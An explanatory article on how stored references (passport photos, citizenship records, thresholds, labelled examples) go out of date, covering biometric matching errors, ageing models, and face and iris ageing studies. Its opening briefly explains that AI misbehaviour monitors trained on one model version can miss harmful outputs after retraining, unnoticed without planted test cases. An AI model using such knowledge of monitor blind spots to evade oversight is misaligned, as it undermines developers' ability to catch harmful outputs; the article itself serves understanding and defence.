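# Out-of-date reference data and changing identities as a cause of AI failures

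## What a stored reference is and how it goes out of date

Many automated systems make decisions by comparing what they observe now with a reference, which is information that people stored earlier. An electronic passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph on the passport chip, and a benefits office checks an applicant's citizenship against a government database. Companies that run AI models use monitors, programs that check a model for signs of trouble by scoring how closely its new activity resembles examples that engineers labelled months earlier. A reference describes a person, a population or a model as of a certain date, and it stays the same when the person ages or becomes a citizen, the users change, or the developer retrains the model. The resulting mismatch may send a traveller to the manual passport desk, or it may let a dangerous output pass without raising an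 alarm.

This section starts with biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, because the field has agreed terms for the parts of a comparison and simple formulas for the errors.

### Matching, step by step

Matching begins with enrolment, when someone captures a reference and stores it. For a passport, the reference is the application photograph. Software finds the face in the photograph, aligns it and passes it through a neural network, which outputs a list of numbers called a template. At the gate, a camera takes a new picture, called the query (or "probe" in many biometrics papers), and the same network turns it into a second list. The system then computes a similarity score from the two lists. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match and the gate opens.

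The score is not a probability. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Watson warn against reading it as a "percentage match" and note that each vendor uses its own scale. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy.

The policy is a trade between two kinds of error, each with its own rate:

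- False non-match rate = same-person comparisons that score below the threshold ÷ all same-person comparisons.
- False match rate = different-person comparisons that score at or above the threshold ÷ all different-person comparisons.

A higher threshold lets fewer strangers through but turns away more of the right people. This trade-off is less severe when same-person and different-person scores lie far apart. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, compared 2,476 frontal studio photographs taken at a German test centre. On a scale from 0 to 1, one commercial algorithm gave same-person pairs an average score of 0.9885 and different-person pairs 0.0554. With the threshold anywhere from 0.755 to about 0.92, it made no false non-matches and 24 false matches in about 6.1 million different-person comparisons. All 24 were pictures of identical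 twins. In such a system, same-person scores, which researchers call genuine scores, can fall a long way before the algorithm rejects the right person, though they can fall less far with everyday cameras.

"False acceptance" and "false rejection" describe what happens to the person rather than the matching error itself, and the outcome depends on what the person claimed. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* gives the example of somebody who truthfully claims never to have registered in a database, whom a false match would cause to be rejected. A stale reference can likewise cause either outcome. At a passport gate, a face that no longer resembles its photograph keeps the right person out. In a search for duplicate applications or against a watch list, the same mismatch lets through a person the operator meant to stop.

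### Records, thresholds, labelled examples and test sets

A field in a government record can serve as a reference without any template or score. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2025) describes SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) as a service that registered agencies use to verify the immigration status and citizenship of people who apply for benefits or licences. SAVE can now query data from the Social Security Administration (SSA), according to Fair Elections Center, a US voting-rights organisation. It quotes the SSA as saying that the citizenship field "merely represents a snapshot of the individual's citizenship status" on the day the person dealt with the agency. When an immigrant takes the oath of citizenship, a field that was correct becomes wrong and stays wrong until somebody updates it.

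Thresholds also contain a reference. To choose one, an operator usually takes a sample of people and finds the score that only a tiny share of different-person pairs reach. The threshold reflects that sample and may suit other people badly. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives results for one algorithm at a single worldwide threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate for pairs from the same region of birth ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. If an operator set the threshold on the group with the lowest rate and later served the group with the highest, the false match rate would rise about fifteenfold with no change to the threshold.

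The reference for a monitor on an AI model is a collection of labelled examples. Engineers label outputs or internal states as acceptable or unacceptable and train a classifier to tell them apart, often a linear probe, which reads the model's internal activations. The classifier scores each new case and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A missed case of misbehaviour corresponds to a false non-match, and a false alarm to a false match. Because the examples come from one version of the model and one period of use, the classifier is fitted to that version and period.

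A less obvious case is a fixed test set, the list of questions developers use to measure successive models. It can go out of date even if all its questions and answers remain correct, because developers choose their next steps partly by the results, and test questions can end up in training data. The same score may then be weaker evidence of ability than it was when the test was new.

### Why a reference stops fitting

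By "ageing", most people mean slow change in the subject. *Biometric Ageing* (Grother, 2014) gives a stricter NIST definition: irreversible changes to a healthy body part, or to the anatomy around it, that make genuine scores fall steadily as the time between two samples grows. Requiring a steady fall excludes temporary effects such as a facial expression, a dilated pupil or the season's humidity, which make scores scatter but do not make a reference old. The pace of ageing also differs greatly among people. Grother and his NIST co-authors point to children and teenagers, whose faces can change more in ten years than an adult's do.

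The word "healthy" excludes injury and disease, which can alter a face or a finger arbitrarily fast. Grother excludes them because they are rare or confined to small groups, so the cost of enrolling those people again is manageable. That reasoning is sensible for a passport office planning its budget, but it is less useful for other references, which usually change suddenly. Naturalisation and legal name changes take effect on a specific date, and fine-tuning, further training that alters a finished model's weights, replaces one model with another from one version to the next.

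The population passing through a gate can change without any individual changing. The threshold can then be wrong for the people who now use the gate, even if every photograph in the database still resembles its owner.

Then there is the measuring instrument. The German test centre photographs each face from 13 angles in one session, which makes it possible to see what the camera's position does when no time has passed at all. When Schulz and colleagues compared frontal pictures with pictures from 45 degrees below, the software could make no template from 11.55% of the latter. About 6.3% of the remaining comparisons fell below the threshold of 0.755. Together that is a rejection rate of 17.12%, by the formula

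rejection rate = failure to acquire + (1 − failure to acquire) × false non-match rate.

A border agency that had moved its cameras between enrolment and travel could easily have mistaken such a figure for ageing. Sensors also wear out, which *Linear regression analysis of template aging in iris biometrics* (2018) mentions as another possible influence on iris recognition. New software can also make stored references out of date. No standard exists for face templates, so an operator who buys a new algorithm has to compute every template again. This is simple if the operator kept the original photographs, but otherwise people must come back to be photographed again.

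Whether an effect of the instrument counts as ageing depends partly on the definition of ageing, which has changed. *Iris Recognition Under Biologically Troublesome Conditions* (2018) quotes an older ISO/IEC definition that covered changes in the body, in how people present it, in the sensor and in other components. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022) limits the term to changes in the body. It also gives "reference ageing" as the preferred term, though researchers still commonly write "template ageing". Two teams using different definitions could therefore report different amounts of ageing for the same rise in errors.

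Some references are wrong from the start. Grother's 2026 talk describes how an accomplice could submit a morph, an image that blends two faces, with a passport application, so that the passport works for two people. Clerical mistakes can also enter one person in a mugshot database under two identities, and a correct match between the two entries then shows up in a test as a false match. The SSA's records contain both stale entries and entries that were poor from the outset. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a US research institute, explains that for years the agency recorded a naturalisation only after the new citizen had visited a local office with documents, so records that had once been correct went out of date. But the agency required no evidence of citizenship for numbers issued before 1972, and did not consistently collect the information until 1981, so many older people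 born in the United States never had a reliable citizenship entry. Frequent renewal helps with stale entries, but where an entry was poor from the outset, somebody has to establish the facts for the first time.

In practice, several causes act together, and a falling score alone is not enough to tell them apart. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) found that children's match scores declined over time in two iris-matching programs, VeriEye and OpenIris. Developmental differences between enrolment groups fully accounted for the decline in VeriEye. Children who were older when they enrolled had more stable templates. In OpenIris, a modest decline remained after correcting for these differences.

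### A model of gradual drift

For slow change in the subject, a small model shows how errors should grow. Suppose that at enrolment genuine scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the mean falls by b each year. After t years the mean is m − bt. The system wrongly rejects a person whenever the score lands below the threshold T, so

false non-match rate after t years = Φ((T − m + bt) / s),

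where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take some invented numbers: m = 0.80, s = 0.08, T = 0.50 and b = 0.01 a year.

| Years since enrolment | Mean genuine score | Distance above threshold, in standard deviations | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 3.75 | 0.009% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3.125 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 15 | 0.65 | 1.875 | 3.0% |
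| 20 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 10.6% |

The mean drops by the same 0.05 in every row, but the error rate rises faster and faster because the scores follow a bell curve. In the early years only the extreme tail of the curve lies near the threshold, so a small shift pushes very few scores across. As the mean gets closer to the threshold, each shift of the same size pushes a larger share of scores across. The error rate grows by about 0.004 percentage points a year at enrolment, 0.22 points a year after ten years and 2.3 points a year after twenty. The acceleration lasts until the mean reaches the threshold, after (m − T)/b = 30 years, when half of all genuine attempts fail.

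A short trial could therefore be falsely reassuring. Even after five years, the model predicts only nine errors in 10,000 genuine attempts, which few trials could distinguish from zero. Making the policy stricter by raising the threshold by 0.05 has the same effect on genuine users as five more years of ageing. An agency could also solve the formula for t to get a renewal interval. Ageing does not change the false match rate in this model, because b affects only same-person scores.

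The invented drift of 0.125 standard deviations a year is plausible. Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain (2017), in *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, estimated declines of 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations a year from police photographs of repeat offenders. The assumption of a bell curve is less secure. Deb and colleagues found that the scatter around their fitted lines was not normal, so they used a resampling method to calculate their margins of error. Departures from normality cause the largest errors in the far tail, which determines the false non-match rate of a good system, so a figure like 0.009% deserves little trust. The acceleration in that rate is more reliable, since any single-humped distribution that slides towards a fixed threshold will produce it for a while.

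The straight line is also a simplification. In 2014 Grother offered it as the version for those who are "lucky, or simplistic", and noted that the pace may depend on age at enrolment, the decline may curve, and each person may have their own slope. If b still averages 0.01 but varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.005, independently of the starting score, the predicted error rate becomes 1.7% after ten years and about 22% after twenty. That is roughly double the earlier twenty-year figure, because the people who change fastest reach the threshold long before the average person does. This is a good reason to measure each person's slope, as *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) does by counting how many bits of a short binary template change per decade.

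Whether a rejected person benefits from trying again depends on what causes the spread s. If s comes entirely from day-to-day noise, from lighting or expression, two independent attempts at the twenty-year mark would both fail only 1.1% of the time. But if it reflects lasting differences between people, the same minority fails on every attempt. Schulz and colleagues found that scores varied more between individual days than over their whole measurement period of more than two and a half years, so the noise is not negligible.

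These quantities depend on the software as well as the face, so better software can make an old photograph usable again. In 2026, Grother presented a comparison in which two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

The formula also covers a sudden change if a single jump replaces bt. With the invented numbers, an event that lowers a score by 0.20 overnight has the same effect as twenty years of drift, but without an early period of rare errors in which an operator might notice a trend. A sudden change is more likely than gradual drift for a monitor whose model has just had an update.

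### Why operators often do not notice

A matching system has no access to the true identities of the people whose samples it compares. The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses "match" for the system's decision and "mated" for the fact that two samples come from the same person, which it treats as a statement that rests on non-biometric information. A successful check shows only that a score met a threshold. In the standard's words, "Confirmation does not determine truth". Researchers in a laboratory know who everybody is and can count the mistakes, but at a working gate, Grother and his NIST co-authors observe, "You don't know who is an impostor, and may not find out".

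An operator cannot tell from the rejection rate alone whether the photographs have aged or fraud has increased. Suppose that 1% of the people who present themselves at a gate are impostors and the system catches practically all of them. With the invented numbers above, the gate rejects about 1.0% of attempts when the references are new and 1.6% when they are ten years old. An operator who attributes the increase to fraud might well raise the threshold, and the gate would then reject even more genuine travellers. After twenty years the rate would be 11.5%, which is high enough that someone would surely investigate the cause.

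Averaging error rates across all references delays that moment. If the references in use are spread evenly between new and twenty years old, the overall false non-match rate in the example is about 2%, although people with the oldest references face 10.6%. Logs of scores help, and in 2014 Grother urged operators to keep them along with identities and dates. But an operator who assumes every rejected attempt came from an impostor, and studies only the accepted ones, will underestimate the drift. After thirty years in the example, the mean score for genuine attempts has fallen to 0.50 and half of them fail, but the accepted attempts still average 0.56, well above the threshold.

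When a gate or a benefits office wrongly turns people away, they know something is wrong and can complain, and a clerk can use other documents to correct the record. When a detection system misses something, nobody knows to complain. A person on a watch list who walks past a camera undetected has no reason to report it, and a monitor that gives a harmful output a low score creates the same log entry as it would for a harmless one. Finding these misses requires examining cases that raised no alarm or planting test cases with known answers.

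## Studies that compare photographs of the same faces over years

To measure how fast a photograph goes out of date, researchers need several dated pictures of each person and must be sure who is in them. Police archives are the richest source, because officers photograph repeat offenders in much the same pose at each arrest. The older public collections were much smaller. According to Deb and colleagues, FG-NET covers 82 people, and only 317 people in MORPH have at least five photographs spread over at least five years.

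### Why group averages are not enough

Grouping pairs of photographs by the years between them and comparing the groups' average scores can mislead, because the groups contain different people. Suppose an archive holds pictures of two men. One man's score against his enrolment photograph falls from 0.70 after one year to 0.66 after five. The other's falls from 0.84 after five years to 0.80 after nine. Both scores fall by 0.01 a year, yet the group averages rise from 0.70 at one year to 0.75 at five and 0.80 at nine, wrongly suggesting that faces grow more like their old photographs with time.

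Deb and colleagues add that a whole group's error rate does not show how any one person's scores change, and that studies are hard to compare when they define age groups differently.

Mixed-effects regression avoids these problems by fitting a trend for the population and a separate trend for each person at the same time. For person i, t years after enrolment, the model is

score = (γ₀ + uᵢ) + (γ₁ + vᵢ) × t + e.

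Here γ₀ is the average person's starting score and γ₁ is the average change per year. Statisticians call these fixed effects because everyone shares them. The random effects, uᵢ and vᵢ, are how far person i's starting score and yearly change differ from the average. The last term, e, is the scatter of single photographs around that person's line, caused by lighting, expression and similar factors. For the two men above, γ₁ would be −0.01, the correct value.

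The model does not need everyone to have the same number of photographs or the same dates, which suits arrest records. It also gives the spread of people's lines at any time:

variance after t years = σ₀² + 2tσ₀₁ + t²σ₁²,

where σ₀² is the variance of the starting scores, σ₁² the variance of the yearly changes and σ₀₁ the covariance between the two. Because of the t² term, people drift apart as the years pass. A researcher can then work out when the slowest-changing half, or all but 1%, of the population will still be above the threshold.

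### Police photographs from 1994 to 2015

Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain of Michigan State University applied this method in *Longitudinal Study of Automatic Face Recognition* (2018). Their larger collection held 147,784 photographs of 18,007 repeat offenders, taken over 16 years by the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida. The smaller one, from another law enforcement agency, held 31,852 photographs of 5,636 people. They ran one commercial matcher on each. At a threshold that falsely matches 0.01% of pairs of different people, or one in 10,000, 99% of people still matched their own photographs taken up to 6.5 years apart in the larger collection and 5.5 years apart in the smaller one. The average person still matched after 16 years.

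The gap between about six years and sixteen comes from differences in how fast people's scores fall. Deb and colleagues repeated the study on the Pinellas photographs with a newer version of the same company's matcher. The average score fell by 0.143 standard deviations a year, and this rate varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.06. Someone whose score falls one standard deviation faster than average loses about 0.20 a year, while someone whose score falls one standard deviation slower loses about 0.08. If the two start with the same score, they are 1.2 standard deviations apart after ten years.

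The 99% period on the Pinellas photographs rose from 6.5 years with the old version of the matcher to 10.5 years with the newer one, although scores declined slightly faster with the newer version (0.143 per year, against 0.136). The period lengthened because the newer version separated same-person scores more widely from different-person scores, so a score could fall further before it reached the threshold.

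Deb and colleagues also used 82,450 photographs of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police, and tested a second matcher on them. Their main result is that 99% of people remain recognisable for 10.5 years with the first matcher and 8.5 with the second. Both figures assume photographs of average quality. Without correcting for quality, the periods on the Michigan photographs were 9.5 years for the first matcher and 5.5 for the second. The corrected figures are better for measuring the effect of ageing alone, but an agency with an ordinary mixture of good and bad photographs should probably plan with the uncorrected ones, since its system will have to match the bad photographs too.

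The "99% of people" figure describes people's fitted lines, but a gate compares single photographs, whose scores scatter around those lines. In the Pinellas data, the scatter had a standard deviation of 0.54. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that at 10.5 years, when 99% of the lines are still above the threshold, close to 2% of individual comparisons would fall below it. The exact figure is uncertain because the scatter did not follow a bell curve.

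How quickly scores fell over time also depended on the software. With the first matcher, white people's scores fell faster than black people's, while men's and women's scores started at different levels but fell at about the same rate. With the second, the trends for men and women were almost identical. Deb and colleagues think the make-up of each company's training photographs probably explains the differences between the matchers.

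The photographs in the two studies end in 2010 and 2015, and the first of Deb and colleagues' matchers came from a company that ranked among the top three in a NIST test in 2014. The periods of 5.5 to 10.5 years are therefore not a sound basis for setting a renewal date for software bought in 2026. The finding that people vary widely is more durable, because it concerns the problem itself rather than the quality of one product.

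### Newer measurements of adult faces

Arrests happen at irregular intervals, and police cameras and lighting change over the years. Schulz and colleagues accepted a shorter time span so that they could control the intervals, cameras and lighting. The German test centre, known as the BEZ, enrolled 492 participants with an average age of about 31. It opened three days a week, and participants could return repeatedly to be photographed by the same cameras under the same lights. The photographs were taken between June 2022 and February 2025.

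Schulz and colleagues compared each frontal photograph with the person's first one and recorded how far the score fell below that of the first photograph compared with itself. For one commercial algorithm, the average shortfall was 0.0093 in the first year, 0.0149 in the second and 0.0155 in the third. The rise from the second year to the third is a better guide to the effect of a year's ageing than the rise from the first to the second, because the first-year data include the first photographs compared with themselves, with a shortfall of zero, and any second photograph would score a little lower even if taken the same afternoon. The rise from the second year to the third was 0.0006, less than a tenth of the standard deviation within either year.

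No comparison scored more than 0.07 below a perfect score, while the threshold that Schulz and colleagues consider realistic, 0.755, is about 0.24 below it. Ageing over less than three years was therefore harmless with this software and these cameras.

The day-to-day noise in these scores was larger than the drift, and Schulz and colleagues also report more variation within a day than between days. A single pair of photographs taken two years apart is therefore very weak evidence about ageing, and a study needs many photographs of each person to find a trend.

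Schulz and colleagues fitted a single line to everyone's comparisons rather than giving each person a separate slope, a weakness that the police studies avoided. The number of comparisons fell from 1,333 in the first year to 264 in the third, so the later averages may partly reflect who kept coming back. A single line also cannot show whether a few people were changing quickly. Schulz and colleagues extend the line into the future and find that it fits the European Union's rules for renewing identity cards. That seems too much to conclude from less than three years of scores, none of which came near the threshold.

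They also found a steeper decline with open-source algorithms than with commercial ones, but they acknowledge that the raw declines are not directly comparable because the algorithms use different scales.

*Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* covers much longer gaps and does fit a line for each person. Its binary templates suit smart cards, because a card can compare two of them by counting the bits that differ. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti compared every pair of photographs of each of 566 people photographed at three or more ages, and measured how the number of differing bits grew with the age gap. The median growth was 1.36 bits per decade for 64-bit templates (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.66) and 2.57 for 128-bit templates (2.05 to 3.14).

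Ganmati and co-authors conclude that shorter templates are more stable, which is true in absolute terms. As a share of the template's length, however, the two drifts are nearly equal, at 2.1% and 2.0% per decade. A longer template normally comes with a proportionally higher limit on differing bits, so the shorter one has no obvious advantage.

The medians in the paper's introduction, 1.06 and 2.27 bits, differ from those in its results. At a threshold that accepts 1% of different-person pairs, the templates reportedly accept fewer than 1% of same-person pairs, which is worse than guessing. Yet the paper also reports a threshold at which both error rates are between 2% and 5%. These results are very hard to reconcile, and the acceptance rates are probably wrong. The slopes come from a separate calculation and agree with other studies that adult faces drift slowly, but they are weak support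 for any particular renewal period.

### Children

Adults' faces change slowly enough that a well-made passport photograph can stay usable for years, but face recognition errors appear much sooner with photographs of children. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) followed 330 pupils aged 3 to 18. From 2016 to 2023, a team photographed them at school every six months with a good camera, indoors and under similar lighting, collecting 3,831 pictures. The researchers then compared each child's earlier photographs with later ones using MagFace, an academic face recognition model, at a fixed threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%.

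| Years between photographs | Average share recognised | Average share rejected | Children in each enrolment-age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 88 to 161 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 65 to 112 |
| 4.5 to 6 | 87.2% | 12.8% | 41 to 89 |
| 6.5 to 8 | 71.3% | 28.7% | 4 to 51 |

Singh and colleagues emphasise the drop after four years and the sharper one after six. Steady change is enough to explain this pattern, without anything particular happening to children's faces around those times. If the scores follow a bell curve, the four rejection rates put the average score 2.2, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold. The average therefore moves towards the threshold in nearly equal steps, at about 0.27 standard deviations a year, and errors accelerate as in the model of gradual drift. This movement is roughly twice as fast as Deb and colleagues found in adults,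 though the comparison is loose because the studies used different software and standardised scores differently.

The age at which a child enrolled also seemed to matter. After 6.5 to 8 years, the software recognised the child in 80.2% of comparisons for the 43 children who had enrolled at 5.5 to 7, but only 63.1% for the 20 who had enrolled at 3 to 5 and 65.6% for the 51 who had enrolled at 7.5 to 9. There is no obvious reason why the middle group should do best, and the groups are small. Singh and colleagues give margins of error, but the margin for a group of four children is about as wide as the one for the group of 51, so it evidently does not reflect how few children there were. The general decline appears in every age group and is much better supported than the ranking of the groups.

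Not all studies of children agree. Singh and colleagues cite work by Chandaliya, Akhtar and Nain (2022) on 7,473 Indian children, with gaps of up to six years, in which a commercial matcher and the academic model ArcFace both recognised more than 98% at the same false match rate. On an earlier version of the school collection, ArcFace recognised 81.1% over three years. Singh and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to ethnicity, since most of their pupils were white, or to the children's ages. Gaps in the Indian collection also averaged only 3.35 years, so many easy comparisons may have raised its overall figure. A fair test would run the same software on both collections and report the results by gap and age. For now, the claim that about three in ten comparisons fail after seven years applies to one algorithm and one group of American schoolchildren.

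### NIST's tests on millions of photographs

The studies so far compare one photograph with another. Police and border agencies often search a whole database instead, to find out whether a person is already in it. An old photograph is more likely to cause an error in such a search, because the right person's similarity score falls as the photograph ages, yet it must still exceed the highest score among several million strangers.

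Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, enrolled the earliest police photograph of each of about 3.1 million adults in a database and searched it with more than 10 million photographs taken up to 18 years later. They set each algorithm's threshold so that only one search in 1,000 for a person outside the database would return anybody. The miss rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person above that threshold. The table gives results for eight of the 104 algorithms.

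| Algorithm | Up to 2 years | 4 to 6 years | 8 to 10 years | 12 to 14 years | 14 to 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-003 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| SenseTime-004 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| SenseTime-005 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Paravision-007 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Microsoft-006 | 1.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Idemia-007 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% | 12.4% | 16.5% |
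| Yitu-005 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 14.2% | 19.3% |
| Cognitec-003 | 5.0% | 12.4% | 20.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% |

Every algorithm in the table missed more people as the photographs got older, but a test on recent photographs would have poorly predicted the size of the increase. The two SenseTime versions have the same miss rate in the first two years, but after 14 years one misses twice as many people as the other. Yitu's algorithm has a slightly lower miss rate than Microsoft's on the newest photographs but a much higher one on the oldest. An agency that expects to keep photographs for 15 years should ask for results on photographs that old.

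Grother and colleagues also found that time mattered considerably more than database size. For all the algorithms they compared, letting up to 18 years pass between photographs raised the miss rate more than enlarging the database to 12 million people.

In most of the misses in the bottom row, the algorithm ranked the right person first but gave the match too low a score for an automatic decision. When Grother and colleagues removed the threshold and checked only whether the right person came top of the list, Cognitec-003 missed 4.0% after 14 to 18 years rather than 34.5%. Ageing would therefore make little difference to a detective who looks through a list of candidates, but an unattended system that acts only on high scores would miss about a third of the people it searched for.

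The table still compares group averages, and some results are affected by having different people in different columns. SenseTime-004 missed 0.43% by the top-of-the-list measure after 12 to 14 years but only 0.25% after 14 to 18, and Paravision-007 also improved. Faces do not grow more like their old photographs again, so the people or pictures in the last group must have been easier to match for some other reason. Grother and colleagues therefore do not estimate a rate of ageing from these data and refer readers to the mixed-effects methods.

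NIST received these algorithms between 2018 and early 2021, and it has continued the tests. In early 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* listed separate winners for border photographs taken at least 10 years apart and police photographs taken at least 12 years apart. ID Tech Wire described a later edition of the report that still measures ageing. The share of difficult photographs has generally fallen. In 2018, NIST considered at least 10% of images a problem because of significant ageing or substandard quality. A year later, it reported that for 5% or more of images, the search often finds the right person, but with a score so weak that a human has to decide.

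By June 2026, Grother's list of the remaining causes of error had four entries: very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury. He illustrated the progress by enrolling a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. A picture taken 17 years later, in 2021, returned the portrait as the top result with a high score, but three other pictures remained difficult. The demonstration involved only one adult man and gives no error rate, but such a result would have been remarkable with the software that Best-Rowden and Jain tested.

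The same talk lists conditions under which a face search should always succeed, including that the stored photograph is "not more than X years old". Grother gives no value for X. No single value would have been correct, because miss rates after 14 years ranged from 2% to more than 30% among the algorithms of 2021, and results differed greatly between children and adults.

### From police and visa photographs to phones and doorways

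Police photographs and visa portraits are about the easiest pictures for a face recognition system, because an attendant is present, the person faces the camera and the lighting is reasonable. Grother's 2026 slides use the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions in which an algorithm can be expected to work, and give limits of only 5 degrees for turning or nodding the head. People who unlock a phone in bed or walk through a doorway are often outside this range.

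In the 2021 NIST tests, which did not focus on ageing, the type of photograph greatly affected accuracy. One mid-ranking algorithm, Anke-002, missed 3.2% of people when searching with police photographs, 7.9% with webcam pictures and 24.5% with pictures from registered-traveller kiosks. Kiosk pictures often cut off part of the face or show people looking down.

A poor camera and an old photograph both lower the score, so their effects add up. In the earlier invented example of gradual drift, the system wrongly rejects 0.6% of genuine users after ten years. If a badly placed doorway camera lowers every score by a further 0.10, the rate at ten years becomes 10.6%, which a good camera would not reach until year twenty. The periods quoted in police studies are therefore likely to be too long for such a doorway, if the software is the same.

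The 99% period also depends on how strict the match threshold is. Before correcting for photograph quality, Deb and colleagues found that lowering the false match rate from 0.1% to 0.01% shortened the period by between 2.5 and 4 years. Best-Rowden and Jain's main results also allow 0.01%, or one false match in 10,000. Apple claims about one in a million for Face ID, its system for unlocking phones, which is a hundred times stricter. A stricter rate clearly shortens the period, but nobody can work out by how much for a phone by simply subtracting more years from the police figures, because a phone also has its own camera and software.

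The people in police archives are also unusual. More than four-fifths of those in Deb and colleagues' collections were men, all were adults, and all had been arrested several times. Grother and colleagues note that drug use can speed up facial ageing, and if it is more common among repeat offenders, their faces may change faster than most people's. The archives leave out children, whose faces change fastest, although many children use phones. Apple warns that false matches, in which one person is mistaken for another, are more likely among children under 13 because their features may not have fully developed, but the warning doesn't cover how long a child's own enrolment will last.

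The police studies establish that scores fall with time, and that some people's fall much faster than others'. There is no reason to expect face recognition on phones or at doorways to be different, but finding out how many years an enrolment lasts on a particular device requires repeated pictures from that device. ROC (2024), a company that develops face recognition software, lists the lack of ongoing benchmarks for identity checks on mobile phones and for unposed pictures as a challenge for the field.

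## Iris, fingerprint and typing studies, and why they disagree

Unlike the face, the iris (the coloured ring around the pupil) was thought to stay the same as people age, and a 1994 patent called its texture "immutable over a person's life". Two research groups later tested this belief and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they used very different data and partly because they defined ageing differently.

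Most iris software turns the iris's texture into a string of bits. To compare two irises, it counts the bits that differ and divides by the number compared. The result, the Hamming distance, is near 0 for two good pictures of the same eye and near 0.5 for different eyes. Ageing would raise the distance between pictures of the same eye.

### The dispute between Notre Dame and NIST

Baker, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse in ICE 2006*, studied 6,797 images of 46 irises from 23 people, all taken with the same camera in the same studio at the University of Notre Dame between 2004 and 2008. They compared image pairs taken at most 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart. False rejections were about 40%, 70% and 150% more common over the longer gap in the three matchers they tried. Thirty-four of the 46 irises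 matched worse on average over the longer gap in all three matchers, so a few unusual eyes could not have caused the increase.

NIST's *IREX VI* (Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov, 2013) examined the question with far more people. It used records from NEXUS, a programme in which registered travellers enter Canada through self-service iris kiosks, and covered 7,876 travellers who had used the kiosks at least forty times over four to nine years. The average distance rose by about 0.0000008 a day, or 0.003 in ten years. For comparison, one traveller's distance typically varied by 0.04 between visits, and using different cameras for enrolment and recognition added 0.05. *IREX VI* found no evidence of widespread ageing, although a small percentage of people got steadily worse scores.

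Notre Dame's researchers counted any rise in errors over time as ageing, whatever the cause, while NIST counted only irreversible changes to the eye. In a 2014 statement, *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging*, the University of Notre Dame accepted that both results could therefore be correct. The broad definition is more useful for predicting how many people a gate will turn away, but the narrow one is better for deciding whether to enrol people again, since a new picture does not help if the problem is the gate's lighting.

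### What a log of successful matches leaves out

Kevin Bowyer and Estefan Ortiz of Notre Dame also objected to the data. The kiosks recorded a distance only when it was good enough for a match, so the worst distances are missing from the log. The table shows how this could affect the record of an invented traveller whose distance on each attempt is equally likely to be any of three values.

| | Possible distances | True average | Average in the log | Attempts that fail |
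|---|---|---|---|---|
| At enrolment, threshold 0.27 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| Ten years later, threshold 0.27 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 1 in 3 |
| Ten years later, threshold 0.24 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2 in 3 |

If the threshold stays the same, the log shows half of the true drift and none of the failures. If the operator has since made the threshold stricter, the log shows no drift at all. The traveller may not notice much either, because with three tries per visit and the old threshold, they still get through on 26 visits out of 27.

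Ortiz and Bowyer (2015) examined 8.9 million NEXUS transactions in *Exploratory Analysis of an Operational Iris Recognition Dataset*. They found that NEXUS allowed three tries and that its operator made the threshold stricter several times as the database grew. Kiosks usually tried the right eye only if the left had failed, but for a period they matched both eyes independently. Average right-eye distances therefore changed over the years because of the matching procedure, not because people's eyes had changed.

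Grother, Matey and Quinn, in a reply also titled *IREX VI* (2015), accepted that the missing distances lower the estimate but argued that the effect is slight. When Bowyer and Ortiz removed all distances above 0.27 from Notre Dame's own data, the estimated drift fell by only about 15%, and a correction of that size would be less than the margin of error on NIST's figure. Grother and his colleagues added that a person whose iris was ageing would show rising distances in the log before the kiosk stopped recognising them, as the traveller does in the second row of the table. A failed first attempt did not matter to them if the same eye matched seconds later, because they wanted to know whether the iris could still be recognised at all.

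This is a good answer for a fixed threshold, but it does not cover the case in the third row. Grother and colleagues estimate that the cut-off removed only 3% to 8% of the relevant comparisons, so the bias at NEXUS was probably much smaller than in the invented example. But a drift of 0.003 in ten years is so small that even a modest bias could matter. The choice of people may also have made the drift look smaller, since a traveller whose iris was no longer recognised would probably have given up before the fortieth successful visit.

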